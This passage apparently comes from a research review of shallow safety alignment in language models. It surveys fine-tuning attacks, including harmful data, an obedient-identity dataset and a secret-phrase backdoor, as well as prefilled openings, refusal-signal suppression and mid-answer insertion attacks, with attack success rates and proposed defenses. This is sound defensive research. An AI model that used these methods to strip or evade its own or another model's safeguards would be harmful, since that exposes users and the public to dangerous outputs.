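| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor, with secret phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

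The constraint prevented most of the damage from all three kinds of harmful data, but the rate of harmful answers stayed near 10% for the obedient identity in both models and for the backdoor in Llama. That is much better than the 80% or 90% seen without the constraint, though repeated sampling might still get past it.

With the constraint, the models still learned most of what the harmless datasets taught. Llama scored 50.1 on summaries with the constraint and 51.7 without it, and 98.5 and 99.1 on database queries. The constraint had a larger effect on Llama's mathematics, where it reduced the improvement from fine-tuning by about a quarter. Llama solved 25.5% of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% after constrained fine-tuning. The constraint also had little safety benefit in this case, because ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K had barely affected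 Llama's refusals. Gemma's accuracy was essentially unchanged, at 63.3% without the constraint and 63.6% with it.

### How much the first five positions matter

To check that the protection comes from the strong constraint on the opening, Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with the same $\beta$ at every position.

| Constraint | Harmful examples | Obedient identity | Backdoor | GSM8K accuracy |
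|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 79.5% | 90.9% | 41.7% |
| β = 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 39.4% |
| β = 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| β = 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Strong on the first five only | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 37.4% |

Without the stronger values at the first five positions, harmful examples did nearly as much damage as in ordinary training. Adding them lowered the rate from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is better evidence than the gradient plots because it shows that changing how the opening is treated changes the model's behaviour. A strong constraint at every position was safer still, but the model could no longer learn mathematics.

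The experiment did not test a strong constraint on five later positions, so it shows that protecting the opening is enough against these datasets, but not that protecting another part of the answer would fail. The strongest uniform constraint also reduced the backdoor's success from 10.9% to 1.4%, so some of the remaining harm might come through later tokens, although this setting also constrained the first token more tightly.

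Warm-up also matters a great deal. The constrained runs in both tables used it, while ordinary fine-tuning did not. For harmful examples, warm-up alone did not help, with a rate of 89.4%. The constraint alone left the rate at 29.1%, and the two together brought it to 4.6%. For the obedient identity, the constraint alone left the rate at 69.6%. The constraint is less effective without warm-up because the weight starts at 1 whatever the value of $\beta_t$, so the first steps are as large as in ordinary training and can break the refusals before the constraint takes effect.

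With Samsum, the constraint without warm-up left the rate at 23.1%, almost the same as ordinary training did. The low figure for Samsum in the results table is therefore due to warm-up and is not evidence that protecting the first tokens helps. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint. That fits the results for the harmful examples and the backdoor, but not for Samsum.

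An, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026). When they repeated the harmful-examples test on Llama-2, the constrained objective gave a rate of 25.2% without warm-up and 6.1% with it. On Samsum without warm-up, the objective lowered the rate only from 22.1% to 20.0%. The effect of warm-up matters when the person doing the training is hostile and can choose the settings.

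### Harm beyond the opening

The constraint protects a model only against training that acts through the first few tokens. Fine-tuning that leaves the refusal opening intact and changes what follows can escape it, as Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) show in *No, of Course I Can!*

An and colleagues likewise object that a constraint tied to fixed positions is fragile, because harmful text in the training data can appear where the constraint is weak. When it did, attack success rates under the constrained objective were still 20.3% for Llama-2 and 51.8% for both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

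Their alternative decides token by token. It compares the aligned model with a copy whose safety training has been deliberately broken. If the broken copy finds a training token much more likely than the aligned model does, the method treats the token as harmful and mostly ignores it. Let $r$ be the aligned model's probability for the token divided by the broken copy's. With the settings in the paper, the weight on the token's gradient is approximately

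$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2r}{1+r}\right)$$

If both models give a token the same probability, $r = 1$ and the token gets full weight. If the aligned model gives it 1/20 of the probability the other model does, the weight is about 0.1.

For openly harmful examples, the method brought the rate to between 1.8% and 3.9% in all three models. For harmful text in other places, the rate was 1.3% for Llama-2, but 33.3% for Qwen and 42.0% for Gemma. An and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the broken copy having seen similar kinds of harm. A deeper problem may be that the aligned model and the broken copy largely agree late in a harmful answer, which leaves the method nothing to detect there. Their measurements show that it suppresses mainly the early tokens of harmful answers, as one would expect if the aligned model itself is shallow.

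The penalty in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* protects about 50 refusal-related tokens, such as "I", "cannot" and "but", wherever they might appear in the answer. The paper also retested Qi and colleagues' position-based constraint on newer models, using GSM8K data of which 10% was harmful. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 94.5% of requests after ordinary training, 80.0% with the position-based constraint and 29.5% with the token penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 87.0%, 78.5% and zero. Qwen's mathematics accuracy was 56.0% with the position-based constraint, no better than before training, and 80.9% with the token penalty.

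*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) takes a more direct approach and builds a limit on harmful responses into the fine-tuning problem. With a poison ratio of 0.5, the harmful-response rate was equal to or statistically indistinguishable from the aligned model's for three models and three tasks. These results are encouraging for openly harmful data, but they do not show how well either method would work against training that leaves the opening refusal intact.

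### Who can impose a constraint

A company that offers fine-tuning for a closed model can impose such an objective, because the customer supplies the examples but the company chooses the loss function, learning rate and warm-up. Qi and colleagues recommend their objective for services such as OpenAI's. It adds only modest computation, since the company can calculate the aligned model's probabilities for the training data once in advance. An and colleagues did this for two reference models and roughly 8,000 examples in about 52 seconds on four GPUs.

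The publisher of open weights cannot require a constrained fine-tuning objective, because anyone who downloads the model can train it with any objective. A well-meaning developer may still choose a constrained objective, or just use warm-up, to avoid losing refusals by accident. To guard against deliberate misuse, the publisher has to build protection into the weights before release. Several research groups have tried to make models whose safeguards survive harmful fine-tuning.

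A safeguard that survives fine-tuning may still not help much if someone can get harmful answers without training the model. In 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models, including one with safety built into its pre-training and one with a "self-destructive" safeguard. The study tried two kinds of tampering that take less effort than fine-tuning. One combined harmful standing instructions with a supplied opening for the model's answer, and the other suppressed the model's internal refusal signal while it ran. Harmful responses increased substantially, and the study recommends testing models against tampering with prompts, internal states and weights before release.

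*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reached a similar conclusion after simple attacks raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), which appears to be a longer version of the same study, proposes a partial remedy, which is to simulate suppression of the refusal signal during safety training so that the model learns to refuse without it. This makes both suppressing the signal and harmful fine-tuning less effective as attacks, but the paper warns that models remain vulnerable to simple attacks as long as they retain harmful knowledge.

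## Training models to recover after a harmful opening

If shallow alignment causes the weaknesses described so far, a model with deeper alignment should have fewer of them. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. After this training, attacks that supplied a harmful opening rarely worked, but attacks that used optimised inputs still succeeded for nearly one request in five.

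### Safety recovery examples

A safety recovery example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to write the refusal next. In the paper's illustration, the answer begins the first step of a bomb recipe, then switches mid-sentence to "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary training data contains almost no answers like this.

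The full objective mixes these examples with harmless ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The harmful tokens appear only as preceding text, so the model does not learn to write them. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and the rest of the time it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses everyday instructions $x'$ from Alpaca, with the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training, so that it keeps answering them the same way. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

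The safety data contained only 256 harmful requests, none of them from the test sets. Llama generated the refusals, and a copy of Llama without its safety training generated the harmful answers. Training made ten passes through this data in 160 steps, with 16 safety examples per step. The model was trained on about 1,280 harmful beginnings, roughly 13 of each length.

Qi and colleagues added this training to the finished chat model because they could not access Meta's alignment data and methods. They consider adding it afterwards a poor substitute for including recovery examples in the original alignment.

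Afterwards, the model's KL divergence from the base model was much higher at the later tokens of harmful answers. The attack success rates show that this change made the model safer:

| Attack | Test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 10 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Supplied opening, 20 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 56.1% | 3.4% |
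| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | Harmful HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised input | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised input | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The harmful openings used in testing came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, while those used in training came from Llama, so the model had learned more than a reaction to one style of writing. But all the tested lengths were within the range used in training, so the results don't show what would happen after several hundred harmful tokens.

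The attacks that still succeed with a supplied opening probably involve a small group of requests. The model probably switches to a refusal almost at once for most requests and hardly ever for a few, perhaps because it does not detect that those few are harmful. If it instead had a 10% chance of switching at every token, whatever the request, supplying 40 tokens rather than 5 would remove 35 of those chances and make the attack about 40 times as successful. The actual success rate rose from 2.8% to 4.5%.

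The win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It would have fallen further if the model had begun refusing many everyday requests. But AlpacaEval is not designed to test harmless requests that sound dangerous, which models are most likely to refuse unnecessarily.

### What shallowness leaves unexplained

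After the recovery training, adversarial suffixes succeeded 18.4% of the time, while supplying the opening directly succeeded at most 4.5% of the time on the same 330 requests. If a suffix only made the model begin by agreeing, it should not work better than supplying the opening. The results before the training were consistent with that explanation, but about three quarters of the suffixes' remaining successes seem to need another one. The suffixes may also suppress later refusals.

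Differences between the two tests complicate this comparison. The supplied openings were openly harmful, which gives the model more reason to stop than a bland agreement does. Qi and colleagues also ran the suffix search ten times and averaged the three most successful runs, because the search sometimes fails. However, only the suffix test included Llama's safety instructions, which should have made the suffixes look weaker.

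Deepening the alignment cut the suffix attack's success rate by half on HEx-PHI and by 71% on AdvBench, so shallow alignment seems to be a large part of why the attack works. Some of that improvement may come from extra training on ordinary refusals, which made up half of the safety examples. The recovery examples cover only answers that start with harmful text, and a model may behave differently when such text follows a safe beginning.

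In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues try to solve both problems by randomly removing the model's internal refusal signal during training, so that the model has to learn to rebuild its refusal.

### Fine-tuning the deepened model

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the deepened model on the same six datasets as the original, using ordinary training. The table shows the share of harmful answers afterwards.

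| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Backdoor, with secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% |

After training on harmless data, the deepened model refused almost as often as before, and it learned the three tasks as well as the original did. A plausible reason is that harmless data mainly disturbs how answers begin, and a deepened model can still refuse a little later in the answer.

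The protection against harmful data was much weaker, because the harmful answers in those datasets train the model to continue at exactly the positions where it had learned to stop. Adding the constraint on the first five tokens, with warm-up, lowered the rate for harmful examples to 5.2%, but the original model with the same constraint had reached 4.6%. The combination did better than the constraint alone for the obedient identity, at 3.0% instead of 8.1%, and slightly worse for the backdoor.

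### A penalty for failing to turn back

Young proposes building recovery into the alignment objective itself. Expected harm gives no training signal beyond the harm horizon, so the proposal adds a term that does:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[\text{Harm}(y)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - P(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{base}})$$

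$R$ is a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that could begin a refusal. $Q$ supplies the harmful text, so the model does not have to write it. At every position, the objective penalises the model for the probability it gives to tokens outside $R$. $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can weaken it at later positions.

Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution has a simple form if training can set every probability freely. Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of writing a recovery token, and let $\beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$. The solution multiplies the probability of each recovery token by $e^\beta$ and rescales, which gives

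$$P^*(R) = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(p_0) + \beta\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \beta P^*(R) - \log\big(1 - p_0 + p_0 e^\beta\big)$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$ is the log-odds. The penalty simply adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of turning back. For a base model that turns back with probability 0.01, the results are as follows.

| β | Chance of turning back at each token | KL divergence at that token | Average tokens until it turns back |
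|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 nats | 6 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.09 nats | 1.7 |

Even a modest $\beta$ makes long harmful continuations unlikely, because the model has a new chance to recover at every token. With $\beta$ at 3, the chance of writing 20 more harmful tokens falls from 82% to 2.5%. The model also accumulates less total divergence, about 2 nats on average before it recovers, compared with 3.5 nats at $\beta$ = 5.

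When $\gamma$ is below 1, the protection weakens as the answer goes on. If $\mu$ is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the chance of turning back is 60% at the first position, 19% at the tenth and 1.5% at the fiftieth. Keeping $\gamma$ at 1 avoids this, but the total divergence over a given harmful text then grows with the text's length. Young expects a trade-off in which a more deeply aligned model may lose some fluency or knowledge.

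In the full objective, however, the KL term weights harmful text by how often the model writes it, while the penalty weights it by how often $Q$ supplies it. If $Q$ supplies an opening 100 times as often as the model writes it, the effective $\beta$ after that opening is 100 times as large. This removes the problem that rare openings caused in ordinary training.

Young's paper reports no experiments, and real training would face some obstacles. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of turning back, raising that chance to one half requires a $\beta$ of 13.8 and a KL divergence from the base model of about 6.2 nats per token. Training with the penalty would also be slow at first. The penalty's gradient on the log-odds of turning back is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.01, whereas a recovery example like those Qi and colleagues used has a gradient of $1-p$, or 0.99. A recovery token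 also may not lead to a refusal. One of Young's examples is "I", which could just as well begin a sentence of harmful advice.

### Refusing at any position

Without such training, chat models rarely begin refusing after starting a harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, counted refusal words in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 800 requests under six attacks. The words appeared within the first five tokens of 478 answers, and later in only two.

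Their training method also uses refusals that follow a harmful beginning, which can be as long as the whole harmful answer. In addition, the model learns to predict "sorry" as the next token at every position of that answer:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

A 200-token harmful answer thus gives 200 training signals to recover instead of one. The idea is similar to Young's penalty, but the gradient is stronger.

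Yuan and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-70B on 60,000 ordinary instructions and 3,000 harmful ones. The six attacks succeeded 70.6% of the time on average when the model was trained on ordinary refusals, and 8.8% of the time when it was trained with the new method. The average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general instructions hardly changed, going from 81.9 to 81.4. For the finished chat model, the method reduced the average success rate from 34.9% to 2.2%, but test scores fell slightly more, with the score on general instructions dropping from 97.8 to 94.3.

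The study also compared several kinds of safety training on the same base model, which helps to separate the effect of deeper alignment from that of extra practice at refusing. One attack, which presents the request as text to complete instead of as a user's message, succeeded 95.0% of the time after training on ordinary refusals, 25.0% with the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, and 4.0% with the new method.

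Another attack hides the request in computer code. It succeeded 86.0% of the time after training on ordinary refusals, at least 73.0% with recovery examples, and 21.5% with the new method. A disguised request may not look harmful until the answer starts to spell it out, which is too late for a model that can refuse only at the start. Late refusal is therefore useful here even though nobody has tampered with the opening of the answer. The new method helped less against an attack that automatically rewords the request, which still succeeded 24% of the time.

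### Discarding the harmful beginning

If a model begins a harmful answer and stops partway through, the user can still read the harmful part. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to withdraw that part. When the model detects that its answer has become unsafe, it writes a special reset token and starts again. The software then discards everything up to that token and shows the user only the new answer. The discarded text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer answer.

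Training starts with supervised examples that contain an unsafe beginning, a reset and a safe answer. A classifier checks that each beginning is already unsafe, so that the model does not learn to reset too early. DPO follows, with two kinds of preference pairs. In the first, the preferred answer begins unsafely, resets and becomes safe, while the rejected answer stays unsafe. In the second, the preferred answer is safe throughout, while the rejected answer begins safely, resets and becomes unsafe. The first kind supplies examples of recovery, which ordinary DPO pairs lack.

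The supervised stage alone had little effect. The models were tested on 1,033 harmful requests with no attack added. After the supervised stage, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers, and 4.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.3% for a model without backtracking. After DPO, it reset in 49.9% of its answers, and 1.5% of all its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for the equivalent model without backtracking. For Gemma-2-2B after DPO, 6.1% of answers were unsafe with backtracking and 10.8% without. Zhang and colleagues also report that backtracking improved protection against four attacks, including one designed to defeat it.

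If a model resets in half its answers when only about 5% would have been unsafe, it must often be resetting after a safe beginning. These false alarms do less harm than wrong refusals because the model still goes on to answer. On the harmful test requests, backtracking delayed the first visible word by about a second and reduced useful output per second by about 12%. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset. On a general test of conversation quality, Llama scored higher with backtracking (7.12 instead of 6.68) and Gemma scored lower (4.96 instead of 5.20).

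Whoever runs the model can make it reset less often by lowering the reset token's score. Lowering the score slightly restored most of the speed and kept safety similar, but lowering it a lot doubled the share of unsafe answers. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers could also lower the score, or read the text the software would have discarded. Backtracking therefore offers much more protection when a provider controls the software.

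Restarting also discards the usable parts of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes that the model name the type of violation and then go back a chosen distance instead of starting over.

### Penalising the base model's preferences

Bach and colleagues take a less direct approach, based on their view that safety training stops before it is complete. At each position in a harmful answer, their method finds the 100 tokens that the base model scores highest relative to the aligned model. It then penalises the square of those tokens' scores in the model being trained. To preserve general abilities, the model also learns on mathematics problems from a teacher whose scores exaggerate the difference between the aligned and base models by 20%.

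They trained four models on the HEx-PHI requests and tested them on 384 AdvBench requests with supplied openings.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The method clearly helps, but the reason is less clear. Most of the penalised tokens are punctuation and common words, and the penalty does not specifically make refusals more likely. Bach and colleagues report that these tokens became more frequent after training and say this confirms that the penalty worked, although a penalty meant to suppress tokens should make them rarer.

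In the one direct comparison, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, simpler recovery examples did almost as well as the new method. Supplying a harmful opening succeeded for 0.8% of requests after training on the simpler examples and 0.5% with the new method, a difference of one request in 384. After later fine-tuning on everyday instructions, 4.4% of answers were harmful with either method, down from 21.4%. Optimised inputs succeeded 1.6% of the time with the simpler examples and 0.4% with the new method, far below the 19.0% that Qi and colleagues measured on AdvBench. Some of this gap arises because Bach and colleagues averaged all five of their searches, including any that failed.

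Scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most about one percentage point for all four models. These tests usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer options, so a model could do well on them and still refuse many harmless requests in conversation.

### A Markov-chain account of depth

None of these methods determines in advance how deep alignment has to be. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, try to derive an answer by treating the model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here a state is the text so far. They define safety depth as the position at which the model refuses, and want refusal to be absorbing, which means that once the model refuses, it keeps refusing.

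In their account, each training step adds a bias towards staying in refusal, and the bias shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ from one step to the next. For the chance of leaving refusal to fall to $\delta$ or less, the number of steps $T$ must satisfy

$$T > \frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log \gamma} - 1$$

as long as the learning rate is high enough. With $\delta$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, this gives 65 steps. A further result identifies the deepest refusal state that becomes absorbing at a given learning rate.

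The result has little bearing on shallow alignment, because it concerns whether a model stays with a refusal, while a shallow model seldom gets from harmful text to a refusal. In the paper's two-state example, the chance of moving from the other state into refusal is 0.2 both before and after training. The formula also gives refusal a "probability" of about 1.5 after 65 steps in that example, so Kao and colleagues rescale the probabilities in their numerical experiments.

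The paper also proposes building training examples by rotating the order of their parts instead of inserting a refusal at a random depth. On HEx-PHI, Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.42 with ordinary refusals, 0.46 with recovery examples and 0.61 with rotation. The judge was a model with only a billion parameters, so these scores are less reliable than most. Kao and colleagues warn that rotation may make the model less useful, and they recommend training on few examples and stopping early. They did not test usefulness thoroughly. The published version, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports higher safety scores from rotation on six models.

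Kao and colleagues also suggest that several shallow models together could replace one deep model. Whether this works depends on how the system combines them. If a single unsafe member is enough to make the whole system fail, each of five models has to fail at most 2% of the time to keep the total below 10%, which is harder than training one model to fail 10% of the time. With majority voting, each model can fail more often as the group grows. By their formula, 25 models could each fail 28% of the time and still meet the 10% target, provided that their failures are independent. They would not be independent if an attacker found one text that works on many models.

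## Harmful turns after a safe beginning

Qi and colleagues' recovery examples always put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Two papers from June 2026 inserted it later, after the model had begun to refuse, and found that the answer could still turn harmful. Both conclude that protecting or lengthening the refusal opening is not enough. If they are right, the weakness extends beyond the first few tokens of the answer.

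### Moving the harmful text

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tests this with a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$ to the same request. The test keeps the first $i$ tokens of the refusal, where $i$ is random, adds the first $q$ tokens of the harmful answer, and has the model continue from

$$(r_1, \dots, r_i,\ h_1, \dots, h_q)$$

With $i = 0$, this would be an ordinary supplied opening.

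Tests with supplied openings can't separate the length of the answer so far from the amount of harmful text in it, because after 40 supplied tokens both are 40 tokens. The two differ in the insertion test. In a 325-token refusal, like the Llama refusal mentioned earlier, the harmful text starts about 160 tokens in on average but may be only 25 tokens long.

In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat received further training on the data Qi and colleagues had used for recovery training. One version learned ordinary refusals, and another learned to refuse after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, averaged over three runs.

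| Further training | Place of the harmful text | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | Inserted in a refusal | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
| Ordinary refusals | Start of the answer | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Recovery from openings | Inserted in a refusal | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from openings | Start of the answer | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |

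For the version trained on ordinary refusals, it made almost no difference where the harmful text appeared. The two rates never differed by more than two points, which is within the variation between runs. On average, the refusal gave no protection against the harmful text that followed it.

Recovery training works better against insertions than the paper implies when it says the training "transfers poorly" to them. The success rate for 25-token insertions fell from 76.6% to 18.4%, even though the training examples included no insertions. But insertions of that length still worked almost five times as often as supplied openings. Recovery training might also do better than it did here, because Qi and colleagues varied the length of the harmful openings from 1 to 100 tokens, while this experiment fixed it at 50.

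The paper's method of counting successes makes the absolute rates hard to trust. The model writes up to 50 more tokens, and the attack counts as a success if that text contains no phrase from a list of common refusal openings. Nonsense therefore counts as harmful, and so does an explanation of why the request is dangerous, as long as it does not repeat "I cannot". The second error seems more likely after an insertion, because the model has already written its refusal phrase and may simply resume the explanation.

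The figures for supplied openings suggest that the method overstates how often attacks succeed. The version trained on ordinary refusals had an attack success rate of 75.3% after 25 harmful tokens. Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, measured no more than 57% on the original chat model, even after 40 tokens. Recovery training also teaches a model to write the exact phrases on the list, so the score may improve more than the answers do.

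### Training on the worst insertion

The paper's remedy is adversarial safety alignment, which consists of two nested problems. The inner problem searches for the partial answer from which the current model most favours continuing harmfully. The outer problem trains the model to refuse from there:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid \tau^*)\big], \qquad \tau^* \in \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{A}} \Phi_\theta(\tau)$$

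Here $\tau$ is a state, meaning the request plus a partial answer, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of states the search covers. $\Phi_\theta(\tau)$ measures how strongly the model favours harm over refusal in that state. The worst state changes as the model trains, so the search has to run again for every training example.

This method adapts adversarial training, a standard way of making models robust. Usually, the search raises the same loss that the training lowers. Here the search uses $\Phi$, while the training uses the ordinary loss on a refusal.

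Searching through every possible partial answer would be impossible, so the experiment tried 32 random positions in the refusal and inserted the same 50 harmful tokens at each. It scored the resulting states by

$$\Phi_\theta(\tau) = H - R$$

$H$ is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for a short refusal phrase, whichever of four is most likely under the model. If the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 0.5 at one position and the refusal tokens 0.05, the score $H - R$ is ln(0.5 / 0.05) ≈ 2.3. At another position the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the score is about 0.7. Training would use the first position, which has the higher score.

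Averaging over tokens makes refusals look more likely than they are. If the first token of a six-token refusal phrase has a probability of 0.0001 and the other five are nearly certain, the geometric mean probability per token is about 0.2, even though the model would begin the phrase only once in 10,000 attempts. Making the first token a hundred times less likely would raise the score by 0.77, only slightly more than the 0.69 from doubling the probability of each harmful token. The search may therefore choose positions where the harmful wording is predictable rather than those where the model is least likely to refuse.

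Recovery training is the special case of this scheme in which the search covers only one position, the start of the answer. The next table compares the two methods on three models, using the shortest and longest harmful texts.

| Model | Training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Recovery from openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
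| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst insertion | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recovery from openings | 18.3% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worst insertion | 1.9% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Recovery from openings | 13.2% | 24.8% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Worst insertion | 0.3% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.2% |

Training on the worst insertion worked much better against insertions in every model. Both methods teach the same refusal phrases, so the scoring problem should matter less in this comparison. Against supplied openings, the new method was about as good on Llama-2 and better on Llama-3.1 for the longest openings, but it was worse on Gemma at all four lengths, by roughly five to seven points.

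A likely reason is that the new method hardly ever trains the model on harmful text at the start of an answer. As the paper defines the insertion point, at least one token of the refusal always comes before the harmful text. The model could learn to stop when a refusal suddenly turns harmful, which is unusual in text, and learn less about harmful text with no refusal before it. Training on both kinds of example seems an obvious next step, but the paper does not try it.

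Both models were also still more likely to continue a harmful answer when the supplied opening was longer. For Llama-3.1 with recovery training, supplied openings succeeded 4.2% of the time at 50 tokens, the length used in training, and 20.6% at 75. With training on the worst insertion, the rate rose from 4.2% to 10.9% between the same two lengths.

The paper also tested four attacks that change only the request, using 200 requests from HarmBench. GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% for the original Llama-2 chat model to 2.5% after training on the worst insertion. Two attacks in which another language model rewrites the request fell from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each, and AutoDAN fell from 0.5% to zero. The test does not show whether this training works better than recovery training or extra practice at ordinary refusals, because it included neither. Qi and colleagues only halved GCG's success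 on HEx-PHI with recovery training, but Bach and colleagues reported a GCG rate of only 1.6% after recovery training in their own tests.

The experiments also do not include a version trained on random insertions, so it is unclear how much the search for the worst insertion contributes. That search accounts for most of the method's extra computation, since each training example requires a harmful score and four refusal scores at 32 positions. The paper does not report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests, although half of each training batch consisted of refusals.

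### Is depth the right description?

Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, found that inserting a few tokens at any step of an answer can substantially change how safely the model continues. They call shallow safety a special case of this vulnerability. Training models on answers with simulated disturbances in the middle made them more robust to insertions and also to attacks on the first few tokens.

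Park and Kim also examined refusal directions, which are patterns in a model's internal state that accompany refusing. How closely a model's state matched these directions did not predict how well the model withstood an insertion. One possible explanation is that the state before an insertion reflects what the model is currently doing, while robustness depends on how that state changes when the text changes. A model that is clearly refusing can still change course after a few inserted tokens.

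*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm persists during a harmful answer and grows clearer as the answer gets longer, though the signal is hard to read from the model's state at the latest content token. In the insertion test, the model may therefore detect the harm but fail to refuse.

One could take these results as a refutation of the shallow account. Qi and colleagues said that safety alignment should be deeper, and by their test the recovery-trained Llama-2's alignment was fairly deep, since only 3.8% of 25-token openings succeeded. Yet 18.4% of insertions of the same length succeeded, so a model can pass their test and still be vulnerable later in the answer. The constraint on the first five tokens, which protected models well during fine-tuning, would have no obvious effect on an insertion 100 tokens later.

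The central claim of the shallow account is about what training changes, and the insertion results fit it well. If an aligned model differs much from its base model only at the first few tokens, then at token 160 it should continue whatever text it finds, as the base model would. As this predicts, the two rates for ordinary refusals are almost identical wherever the harmful text began. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* does not dispute that alignment is shallow, and its main theorem is meant to explain why.

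The results do refute the definition of the cure. Deep safety alignment, as Qi and colleagues defined it, covers only harmful text at the start of an answer. To cover insertions, the definition would have to allow any earlier text $c$ before the harmful text:

$$P(h_{>k} \mid x, c, h_{\le k}) \text{ is small for every } c \text{ and } k$$

If $c$ is empty, this is the original definition, and if $c$ is the beginning of a refusal, it covers the insertion test. The goal is far more demanding, because training can cover a range of lengths but only a tiny fraction of possible texts. This reading, in which the 2026 papers generalise the shallow account, seems to be the better one.

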